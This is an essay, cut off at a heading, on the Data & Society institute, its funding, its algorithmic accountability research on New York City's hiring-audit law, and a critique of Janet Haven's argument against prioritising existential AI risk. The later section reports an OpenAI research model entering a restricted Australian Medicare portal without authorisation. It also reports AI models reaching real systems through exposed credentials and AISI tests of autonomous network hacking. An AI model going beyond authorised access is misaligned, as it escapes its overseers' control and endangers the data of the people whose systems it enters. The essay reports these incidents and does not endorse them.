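# Data &amp; Society under danah boyd and Janet Haven

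## The institute and its two leaders, 2013 to 2026

Data & Society is a nonprofit research institute in New York that studies how AI, automation and the large-scale collection of data affect people and institutions. The American social scientist danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, founded it in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, where she worked. Janet Haven, a former grant-maker, has been its executive director since September 2017. The institute had about 45 full-time employees, according to its tenth-anniversary programme (Data & Society, 2024). They do research, much of it fieldwork among people who live or work with automated systems, and try to get the findings to legislators, journalists and companies.

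The institute calls its approach sociotechnical, meaning that it studies a technical system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. An engineer evaluating a program that ranks job applicants might ask how accurately it predicts performance. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask who chose the measure of performance, whether recruiters ever overrule the ranking, and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

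The institute studies systems already in use, which separates it somewhat from people whose main concern is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. That concern is largely about systems more capable than the present ones, and fieldwork on present systems can directly resolve little of the debate about it. Haven has argued against building AI policy around existential risk. boyd distrusts both optimistic and fearful prophecies. She told the sociologist Elif Buse Doyuran, in the interview *A Sociology of Dragons* (2025), that she had "always loathed hype and fear cycles".

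### The founding

In 2013, "big data" was the fashionable term for very large sets of records, such as purchases, clicks or phone locations, that software searches for patterns. boyd came to the subject with training in computer science and a 2008 doctorate from Berkeley, where she wrote her dissertation on the social lives of American teenagers online. Her CV from June of the institute's founding year lists her as a senior researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, with other posts at New York University and Harvard (boyd, 2013).

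danah boyd has given two reasons for starting the institute. In Carnegie Council's *The Risks and Rewards of Big Data, Algorithms, and Machine Learning* (2017), the interviewer Stephanie Sy asked whether a technological upheaval had prompted it. boyd answered that the issues had been "going on for a very long time", but that everybody was suddenly paying attention to them.

The other reason was the shortage of academic jobs. Universities train far more PhDs in the humanities and social sciences than they can employ, and while think tanks and companies hire some of the rest, they seldom pay for long, in-depth qualitative work. As boyd told Doyuran, she wanted a place outside the university where people could do that kind of research. She also said that "there has never been a funding model for it", which partly explains the institute's later money troubles.

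Sources differ on whether the institute dates from 2013 or 2014, and either date is defensible. boyd set it up in 2013, and in December Boing Boing's *NYC think-tank devoted to critical analysis of Big Data seeks fellows* (2013) carried its call for a first class of fellows. The institute launched publicly in 2014. It announced the names of its twelve fellows in June, and they began work in a borrowed meeting room. The timing was good because the White House had finished a 90-day review of big data and privacy a month earlier, as Data & Society noted on its announcements page.

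In its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023), the institute calls Microsoft's contribution "a generous gift" but gives neither the sum nor any conditions. Data & Society lists only two donors for 2013, Microsoft Research and Microsoft Corporation, the second with a grant running to 2015. Contributions in the first tax year, which ended in May 2014, totaled $1,367,500, according to ProPublica's *Data & Society Research Institute*, a page that reproduces the institute's tax filings. Microsoft therefore gave at most that amount in the contributions recorded for that year. Its share may have been smaller, since other donors could have joined between January and May 2014, and any Microsoft money recorded in later years would be additional.

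Foundation grants soon followed. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation made two in 2014 totalling $1,275,000, which Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* reported as $1.2 million. The larger, $875,000 over three and a half years, paid for work on privacy and trust in young people's digital learning. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute*, the other $400,000 was for studying "intelligent systems", software that exercises judgement in place of human managers, in fields such as medicine, finance and transport. So within its first year the institute had a project on what people would now call AI.

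In November 2014, the Ford Foundation approved $100,000 for one year. Inside Philanthropy also counted the Gates Foundation and Omidyar, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, among the early backers. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* lists a grant that paid for a workshop on the social, cultural and ethical dimensions of big data.

### The handover from boyd

Until September 2017 boyd ran the institute herself. ProPublica lists her as president from the first filing that names officers, and lists no executive director before Haven. A speaker biography from those years, Personal Democracy's *danah boyd*, says she founded the institute in 2013 "and currently runs" it. She kept her job at Microsoft Research throughout this time, and the institute's filings list her compensation as zero in every year.

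Haven had begun her career in technology start-ups in Central Europe, where she lived for more than fifteen years. She then spent over a decade overseeing grants on technology, human rights and governance at the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network of the financier George Soros, which had funded the institute since 2014. She was the institute's director of programs and strategy before her promotion.

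When Data & Society announced Haven's promotion, it said that boyd would stay on as president and concentrate on governance, outreach and new research. Haven took over the management, while boyd still led the board to which Haven answered. This arrangement lasted five years. In October 2022 Data & Society (2022) announced that the board had unanimously chosen Charlton McIlwain to succeed boyd as president, though the tax filing dates the change to August. McIlwain, a vice provost of New York University who wrote *Black Software*, a history of race and the internet, had sat on the board since February 2021. boyd chose not to renew her board term, which ended on 1 March 2023.

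She has been an adviser since then, and a fairly distant one by her own account. The staff used to keep her informed, she joked to Doyuran, and "no longer have any reason to ensure that I know anything". Her publications since March 2023 therefore represent her and her co-authors' views, not the institute's position. She is now the Geri Gay Professor of Communication at Cornell University and a trustee of the Computer History Museum, according to the museum's page *danah boyd*. Her recent research has been on the US census. She spent four years inside the Census Bureau to learn how officials make data that the public will accept as legitimate. Her book on the 2020 count, *Data Are Made, Not Found*, appeared to be a month from publication in late August 2026, based on her blog post in the feed archive TagTeam.

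Looking back, boyd values the institute's gatherings more than its publications, and thinks its real legacy is the network of people it built. This is a founder's judgement and hard to test, but it fits an organisation that had fellows before it had much of a research staff.

Haven still leads the institute. She signed its April 2026 annual report as executive director, and its website listed her under that title in June 2026.

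### Haven on the National AI Advisory Committee

Haven served on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) from 2022 to 2025, according to her official Data & Society biography, though she is often wrongly called a current member. NAIAC, a US federal body with no power to make rules, advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. Its subjects include the state of AI science, the workforce and American competitiveness.

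Members of the public nominate candidates, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints members from those nominees. A term lasts three years, and a member may serve two in a row. Haven joined with 26 others from universities, companies and nonprofits, as Data & Society (2022) announced that April. Her dates match one full term. She chaired the working group on rights, trust and safety, and while she was a member the committee issued a statement on existential risk. In 2024 she also became an expert adviser to the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

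### Income and donors

In the year to 31 May 2025, the latest with a public tax filing, the institute took in $6,606,356 and spent $6,671,515. Pay, payroll taxes and benefits made up about 82 per cent of the spending. Selected years from the filings show roughly how its finances have changed since the founding.

| Year to 31 May | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
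| 2014 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 2018 | 7.18 | 5.15 | 8.32 |
| 2022 | 3.29 | 5.25 | 9.79 |
| 2024 | 5.86 | 5.94 | 10.11 |
| 2025 | 6.61 | 6.67 | 10.05 |

The institute's reported revenue varies more from year to year than its actual finances do. Charities that follow American accounting rules record a multi-year grant when the donor promises it without conditions, so one good year can include income for the next three. The same rule can hide a fall in cash. Data & Society's audited *Financial Statements* (2026) show a loss of only $65,159 for the year to May 2025, but cash fell from $7.7 million to $5.1 million, while money that donors had promised but not yet paid nearly doubled. The institute had about $3.8 million available for general spending over the following year, enough for about seven months at the current rate, although it can also spend restricted gifts on the projects their donors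 specified.

Three donors supplied about 64 per cent of revenue, up from 46 per cent the year before. The institute does not name them in its accounts. MacArthur, which in 2024 awarded the institute $1.4 million over three years, may well be one of them, depending on when the institute booked the grant.

Data & Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 23 supporters, including the Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Mellon, Mozilla, Robert Wood Johnson and Hewlett foundations, Omidyar Network and Open Society. Hewlett awarded $600,000 for general operating costs over three years from July 2023, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Data & Society*. In the annual report, the institute describes itself as "funded entirely by charitable giving", though about one per cent of its revenue, $70,707, came from government grants, and its listed supporters include the National Science Foundation, a federal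 agency.

### Two opposite complaints

Complaints about the institute's independence come from two sides. One is that corporate money compromises it. Microsoft, which sells AI, paid to start an institute that studies AI, and boyd stayed on Microsoft's payroll while she presided over the institute's board. boyd grants that people object to corporate funding "for very good reasons". The arrangement is a formal conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft shaped any finding. The institute has dealt with the larger part of the conflict by taking no Microsoft grants after 2017.

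The institute has also had a gift acceptance policy since January 2020. It refuses money from donors whose conduct clearly conflicts with its values or who might seem to influence its work. It publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000, along with its tax filings and audits. In the 2023 statement, it acknowledges that relying on donations carries risks to its integrity.

Outsiders can check only part of this. The published list gives donors' names and years but no amounts. It also includes an "Anonymous" entry for 2022, two years after the policy began. The policy allows such entries because donors must identify themselves to the institute but not to the public, so readers have to trust the institute about who the donor was.

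Data & Society still receives some money with roots in technology. The Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab is among its current supporters, and the Hewlett, Packard, Omidyar and Newmark fortunes all came from computing or the internet. A foundation with an old fortune is much further removed from the research than a company whose products are being studied, but it is not completely separate.

Giving up corporate grants has limited the institute's research, if boyd is right. She told Doyuran that companies had been much more flexible than foundations about risky, in-depth work, and that the institute can no longer pay for it at the level it once did. The accounts partly support her, since 86 per cent of contributions in the year to May 2025 came with donor restrictions. However, some of those restrictions only fix the year in which the institute may spend the money, and both the MacArthur and the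 Hewlett grants are for general support. Total spending is also far higher than in the early years, so any shortage must be in the kind of money rather than the amount.

The other complaint comes from the right. InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society*, a profile from a conservative project that tracks advocacy groups, calls the institute "left-of-center" and accuses it of promoting censorship of online speech and applying critical race theory to technology. It also says that left-leaning foundations fund the work. The evidence for the censorship charge is thin, consisting largely of a 2017 essay on the limits of free speech and research on media manipulation that dealt mainly with the far right. Studying far-right manipulation does not amount to calling for censorship, even if one objects to the choice of subject.

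InfluenceWatch has a stronger case on the institute's political leaning. When MacArthur renewed its support in 2016, it described an institute that took no particular position on the issues it researched and worked to promote informed debate. In the 2025 report, the institute says it wants technology companies and "tech oligarchs" to lose power, and communities and movements to gain it. It now calls itself a research and policy organisation, and its newest programme, AI Civics, is meant to help communities exercise power over AI. These aims are openly political, but they are not partisan in the narrow sense of working for a party's candidates, which American law forbids charities of this type from doing.

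The institute responds that it chooses projects and methods, and decides what to publish, solely on its own analysis and "without political or financial influence". That promise concerns outside pressure and does not address whether staff and donors with similar views will tend to ask similar questions. The gift policy may add to the problem. The institute examines would-be donors for a "visible commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion", among other things, so the policy that keeps out compromising corporate money also favours donors who already agree with the institute.

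## Algorithmic accountability: the idea and the studies

Algorithmic accountability means that those who build or use an automated system must explain its effects to others who can impose consequences. *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), the institute's fullest treatment of the subject, takes its definition from the sociologist Mark Bovens, who described a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor has to justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. When an energy company wants to drill on federal land, the company is the actor, and the agency that can refuse the permit is the forum.

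People often use "accountability" for weaker things. An employer that scores job applicants with software might publish a description of the software (transparency), tell a rejected applicant why she scored badly (explainability), and compare the scores of men and women (a fairness metric). It could do all of this and still answer to nobody. A regulator with the power to make the employer stop using the software could hold it to account with fairly crude information. Moss and colleagues likewise do not count voluntary audits as accountability, because the company that runs the system also judges it, though they grant that such audits have important effects.

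The institute began with a loose idea of accountability. In *Primer*, a paper for an early workshop, Kneese, Rosenblat and boyd (2014) called it a matter of "checks and balances to power" and asked what part journalists might play. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, a primer first prepared for a congressional briefing, Caplan, Donovan and colleagues (2018) defined it more specifically as assigning responsibility for harm when algorithmic decisions lead to discriminatory and inequitable outcomes. They complained that few laws required anyone to audit such decisions, and said that standards and enforcement were "long overdue" in housing, healthcare, hiring and banking.

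The 2018 definition is narrower than the later actor-and-forum definition in two ways. It applies only after harm has happened and only to unequal harm, so it would seem to exclude a program that rejected good applicants of every race at random.

### Five traps in one hiring tool

Much of the technical work on biased software has focused on fairness metrics. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that this work rests on a mistake, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment, and software is only one part of those systems. They described five traps that people fall into when they forget this. Their main example is a risk score that judges consult before a trial, but the traps apply equally to hiring tools. Suppose a retailer buys a program that scores résumés from 0 to 100, and the vendor guarantees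 that men and women reach the pass mark at nearly equal rates.

The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. The vendor's guarantee covers only the scores, and the retailer's recruiters still choose whom to hire. If they pass over high-scoring women more often than high-scoring men, equal pass rates will not produce equal hiring. Selbst and colleagues make this point about judges, who follow risk scores only some of the time.

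Suppose the vendor now sells the same program to a hospital. This is the portability trap, which means moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions are wrong. A shop might define a good hire as someone who stays for a year, but that is a poor definition of a good nurse. Programmers fall into this trap partly because they learn early to value reusable code.

The formalism trap is to think that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. The résumé program can wrongly reject a strong applicant or wrongly pass a weak one. The first mistake ends the application, while the second leads only to an unnecessary interview, so one would worry more about wrongful rejections. In court, a mistaken "high risk" score can keep someone in jail, so wrongful high scores are the greater worry. Some mathematical definitions of fairness conflict with each other, and there is no mathematical way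 to decide which one suits shops and which suits courts. Under American discrimination law, procedure also matters. Showing a large gap between groups is only the first step. The employer may then show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant may reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less.

A tool also changes how the people around it behave, and overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. Applicants will learn which words the program rewards and put them in their résumés. Recruiters may stop reading the résumés with low scores. After a year, the program could be scoring résumés very different from the ones the vendor tested it on.

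The last trap, solutionism, is failing to ask whether the problem needs software at all. If women avoid the retailer because its shifts are unpredictable, better scoring will not help. Selbst and colleagues recommend that designers ask this question first, then work through the other traps in reverse order.

Their paper is a conceptual argument. It establishes several ways a fairness guarantee can fail, but not how often each one happens. The remedy is also rather open-ended. They concede that nobody can design for every social circumstance, and suggest including at least one social element along with the technical one, such as the recruiter along with the score. A designer can do that, but she still won't know when she has included enough. To their credit, they also want designers to compare a new tool with the human process it would replace, and they don't romanticise that process.

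### The parts of an impact assessment

An outside body that can't judge a system by a fairness metric alone needs a fuller account of it. The institute's main candidate is the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of whom a system may harm and how, which the outside body can use to judge the system and demand changes. Haven has since raised the idea in Senate testimony. Moss and colleagues examined five older kinds of assessment, covering city budgets, the environment, human rights, data protection and privacy, and found that all of them share the same ten parts, each of which can fail in its own way.

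| Part | What it settles | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or norm gives the process force | The law is too vague to bind anyone |
| Actors and forum | Who must answer, and to whom | The company acts as its own judge |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment | Exemptions let companies dodge it |
| Time frame | Whether it comes before or after launch, and how often | It comes too early to know the design |
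| Public access | Who can read the results | Secrecy or jargon shuts readers out |
| Public consultation | Whose views the assessors hear | Officials listen and change nothing |
| Method | How assessors gather evidence | A checklist never reaches real-world effects |
| Assessors | Who does the work | They need the goodwill of the industry |
| Impacts | What assessors measure | The common measure omits some harms |
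| Harms and redress | What injured people can do | They have no way to report a missed harm |

The last two rows contain the central claim of *Assembling Accountability*. An "impact" is a measure that institutions agree on so that they can act together, and a harm is what a person suffers. An assessment can measure the impact well and still miss the harm. With a hiring program, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm would be losing a job unfairly.

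Moss and colleagues give the example of consultants Facebook hired in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, where violence had driven more than half a million Rohingya into Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed about 60 people and reported effects on rights including security, privacy, freedom of expression and standard of living. Their report did not use the word "refugee" or any synonym for it. Its categories came from human rights law and were respectable, but they did not include displacement, the largest thing that had happened to the Rohingya.

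The authors also argue that impacts and accountability develop together. Until somebody decides who is responsible for what, there is harm but no agreed impact to measure. The history of environmental assessment makes this seemingly circular claim more plausible. The United States has required such assessments since 1970, and decades of lawsuits, legislation and research have widened what they cover, from chemical pollution to traffic and damaged archaeological sites.

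*Assembling Accountability* recommends no particular arrangement of the ten parts, arguing that the people affected should help to choose it. The list therefore works better for finding faults in an existing scheme than for drafting a new one. Canada's federal government, for instance, makes agencies fill in an electronic questionnaire that produces a risk score. Critics objected that the agencies are reporting on themselves, mostly in yes-or-no answers. The defence department then skipped the assessment for a hiring tool because the tool did not make the "final" decision.

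### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, the best-studied test of these ideas, has the same loophole. The city enacted it in 2021 and put it into effect in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. A bias audit compares a system's results across groups, such as sexes or races. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

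The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool.

The audit mainly produces impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool passes 600 of the men and 400 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 40% / 60%, or about 0.67. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

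American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 can publish it and keep using the tool, although federal discrimination law still applies.

A single ratio can mislead. If a tool selects six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but with so few applicants the gap could easily be chance. A tool that passes 99% of men and 90% of women has a high ratio, 0.91, yet it rejects women ten times as often. The ratio also doesn't show whether the rejected applicants were qualified or whether the score is related to the job. The New York law covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so its bias audits do not test for age. Yet the first case of algorithmic hiring bias that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission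 settled, in 2023, concerned software that automatically screened out older applicants.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave them to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software to run these audits, write in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that other cities should handle some matters better, including the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered.

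### Counting compliance

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024), from Cornell University and Data & Society, tried to find out how many employers were obeying the law. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after it took effect. The students acted like job seekers but did not submit applications. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, including time checking its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers.

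| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The study can't show that around 95% of employers were breaking the law, and Wright and colleagues are careful not to claim it. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, might be waiting for an auditor, or might never have heard of the law. It might have emailed its notices, which the students would not have seen, or posted them somewhere obscure. It might also have had an audit done and hidden the result. Only some of these would break the law, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26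 employers that completed their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample also leans towards professional jobs, because it came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates. Conditions may have changed since 2023.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fell below that level, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer has a reason to withhold a bad ratio, since it could help someone sue under federal law, at a cost well above the city's fines. This doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, because the auditors' recollections are second-hand and the unposted audits can't be checked. Still, I would not treat the published ratios as a fair sample of hiring software, and neither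 do Wright and colleagues.

The audits also left out about a fifth of the ratios because the groups made up less than 2% of the data, an omission the city's rules allow. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous people.

### The state's audit and the law today

Students have no power to demand documents, but enforcing the law is the job of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found 17 possible problems at the same companies, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors could not be certain, because they faced the same vague definition as everyone else, but the gap suggests that the department missed real problems.

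The department depended on complaints, and it received two in two years. When the auditors placed 12 test calls about complaints, only three reached the right place. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, quotes the Comptroller's verdict that enforcement was "ineffective". Misrouted calls can't fully explain why there were so few complaints. Applicants also seldom know that a program has scored them, let alone whether the law covers it.

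The law is still in force, and enforcement may be about to improve. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale, another law firm, tells companies in its alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from a department with more money and staff. That forecast covers consumer and worker protection generally, and hiring software will be only one of the department's concerns. A 2025 bill in the New York State Senate goes further than the city's law and would require impact assessments by an impartial auditor for hiring tools used by employers with 100 or more staff.

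### Red-teaming

AI developers often rely on a different test called red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. Data & Society argued in a 2023 policy brief, and again in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), that red-teaming is not enough on its own.

The actor-and-forum definition gives one reason. A red team that works for the developer may find a serious flaw, but the developer still decides whether to fix it and whether to tell anyone. Another reason, which Moss and colleagues point out, is that systems can do harm while working exactly as specified. A facial recognition system can get an innocent person arrested by matching the wrong face, but even one that never makes a mistake can frighten people away from a protest, and a team looking for errors would have nothing to report. Unlike a bias audit, though,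 red-teaming can be done before release, when there are no hiring decisions or arrests to count.

### Cost and false comfort

Some employers have responded to Local Law 144 by giving up the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found this happening even without enforcement, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Critics of regulation can fairly call this a drawback. Whether applicants lose out depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and no law requires anyone to audit them. Wright and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether fewer algorithms would mean less discrimination overall. They would like employers to publish figures for human recruiters as well, which seems right to me, though it would add to the burden on employers.

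The other objection is that audits make bad systems look respectable. Moss and colleagues share this worry and warn of "ethics washing" where companies define what compliance means. boyd and her co-authors have since made the related argument that accountability work can itself be a decoy.

The institute's researchers mostly reply that weak audits need strengthening. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and would put every audit in one public repository. They also think the present law does some good, because it makes employers stop, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from a few employers describing their own conduct. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they concede that any figure would be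 arbitrary. A minimum would at least give the city something to enforce, but vendors could tune a tool to meet it without necessarily making it better at choosing staff.

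## Janet Haven's argument against centring AI policy on existential risk

Algorithmic impact assessments deal mostly with familiar harms, such as unfair hiring, but Haven believes that they would also help against much larger dangers. She made this case to the US Senate on 6 December 2023, at one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings at which senators heard from outside experts. The day's theme included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, advised the senators to begin with the harms that AI was already causing. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

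1. Nobody can prove or disprove a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. No evidence available in 2023 justified making an uncontrollable superintelligence, or a machine that attacks critical infrastructure, the main concern of policy.
3. Researchers and journalists have documented harms that AI is causing now.
4. Attention to doomsday scenarios can distract lawmakers from those harms.
5. Testing, impact assessments and the option not to use AI reduce present harms and also guard against future ones.
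6. Technical work on alignment, which tries to make an AI system act as its developer intended, cannot tell anyone whether the intended purpose is just.

Therefore, Congress should start with present harms and should not centre AI policy on existential risk.

Haven accepts that AI could end in catastrophe, calling the possibility "important to take into account" and "to be sure, a risk". But she puts doomsday scenarios on the same spectrum as other risks from advanced technology, and sees no need for a separate approach to regulating them.

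Haven is less clear about how much room she leaves for such work. In one place she objects to focusing "exclusively, or even primarily" on hypothetical threats, which would still allow them plenty of attention. In another she wants policymakers to focus on urgent issues, "not the hypothetical risks of an unknown future", which would allow very little. Her closing advice, to begin with what Congress can control now, fits the milder reading, which is also easier to defend.

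### Testing a forecast of doom

Haven's source for the first premise was Jenna Burrell, then the institute's director of research. Six months earlier, AI executives and researchers had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, Burrell (2023) replied that such warnings create urgency but are "ultimately unfalsifiable", because nobody can disprove something that hasn't happened yet. She drew on Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who argued in 2010 that technologists focus on a future "just around the corner" and so escape responsibility for the present.

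Burrell's own examples weaken the claim. She cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and Elon Musk's that self-driving cars would imminently replace human drivers. By 2023 there was a shortage of radiologists and people were still driving, which falsified both forecasts, or at least their timing. A forecast with no date cannot be falsified by delay, but forecasters can correct that fault by giving a date.

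The failed predictions do support the more modest point that confident forecasters deserve less trust than they get, but these forecasters err in both directions. In October 2023 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, sent NAIAC a comment urging strict controls on advanced AI. *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) quotes Hinton as saying that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, and no longer did.

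The more serious objection comes from Haven's own statement. She told the senators that researchers had tested whether generative AI could create new poisons and bioweapons, and had learned from this how a model "might present an existential threat to safety". If a test can show that, the threat is at least partly open to evidence. For AI to help kill everyone in this way, a model must be able to design a dangerous pathogen, somebody must be able to make it, and public health defences must fail. Researchers can test the first condition and perhaps some of the second. Nobody can run an experiment on the whole sequence, so the premise holds for the scenario as a whole but not for some of its most important parts.

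Developers now write some of these parts down in testable form. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

Even where nobody can test the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, little follows about priorities, because the likelihood of a catastrophe remains an open question.

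### The evidence in 2023 and in 2026

Haven's second premise is about evidence. She argued that politicians who tried to prevent a nuclear apocalypse in the last century knew what nuclear weapons did to people and cities, and she saw "no equivalent real world evidence" for AI. The comparison is a good one, but it sets a lower standard than she may have meant. No nuclear apocalypse had ever happened, so the politicians had evidence only of a capability, from which they inferred the risk of something much worse.

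Considerable evidence now exists for one of the capabilities Haven had listed as thought experiments, a "hyper-powerful machine that finds and attacks vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure". On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike earlier networks of this type, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find, and AISI spent five months building it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The OpenAI models worked without human help.

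| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both.

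The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the target as an ordinary business network, and breaking into one is different from shutting down a power station.

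On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It reached public and non-public files, according to the Australian government's account in Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

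Criminals are also using AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. In *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 news release, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

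This changes the part of Haven's premise that concerns infrastructure. A machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in computer networks now exists, and engineers can measure how well it works. Haven had also denied that such scenarios were "tractable safety engineering problems", but this one now is. By her own standard, hacking by AI is now a present risk rather than a hypothetical one, and Congress should treat it as such.

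The half about uncontrollable superintelligence depends on a takeover by a system that is both highly capable and persistently beyond human control, and then on some route from there to extinction. The 2026 evidence makes the capability more believable but reveals little about the other two conditions. In the Zero Energy test, the models showed great skill while doing what the testers had asked. In Australia, a model went where nobody had authorised it to go, but the result was fairly minor.

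It also doesn't show that Haven was wrong in 2023. She wrote that there was "currently" no evidence to justify a primary focus on these scenarios, and later evidence can't count against that claim, though it is a reason not to wait. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to break into its small, weakly defended network. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardened one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Legislatures move much more slowly. New York City took at least 18 months to bring its hiring law into effect after passing it. If lawmakers act only once a danger is well documented, the rules may arrive several generations of models too late.

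Haven has a partial answer, since she also asked Congress to require testing and reporting, which would produce evidence earlier. She named AI "hijacking critical infrastructure systems" as a threat that such rules could help to discover. Her advice was good, though it is hard to reconcile with calling that threat a thought experiment.

### The weight of present harms

The third premise is the least controversial. Haven listed damage to workers' jobs and opportunities, heavy use of water and energy, racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing. She cited published sources for each.

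Documenting harms doesn't show which matter most, however. People who put existential risk first usually reason from its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which would outweigh most of the items on Haven's list. This calculation is weak because nobody knows how to measure the probability, and anyone free to invent it can justify almost any policy. Haven's point that forecasts become less reliable over longer periods is a fair reply, and a better one than unfalsifiability. But she offers no estimate of her own, so it is hard to tell how likely a catastrophe would have to be before she gave it more weight.

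She also appealed to public opinion, saying that most Americans worried about AI's effects on hiring, healthcare and privacy, and that Congress should respond to its constituents. This is reasonable to tell elected politicians, but it makes her conclusion depend on what voters currently think. If they came to fear extinction more than biased hiring, the same argument would favour focusing on existential risk.

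### Does doom distract?

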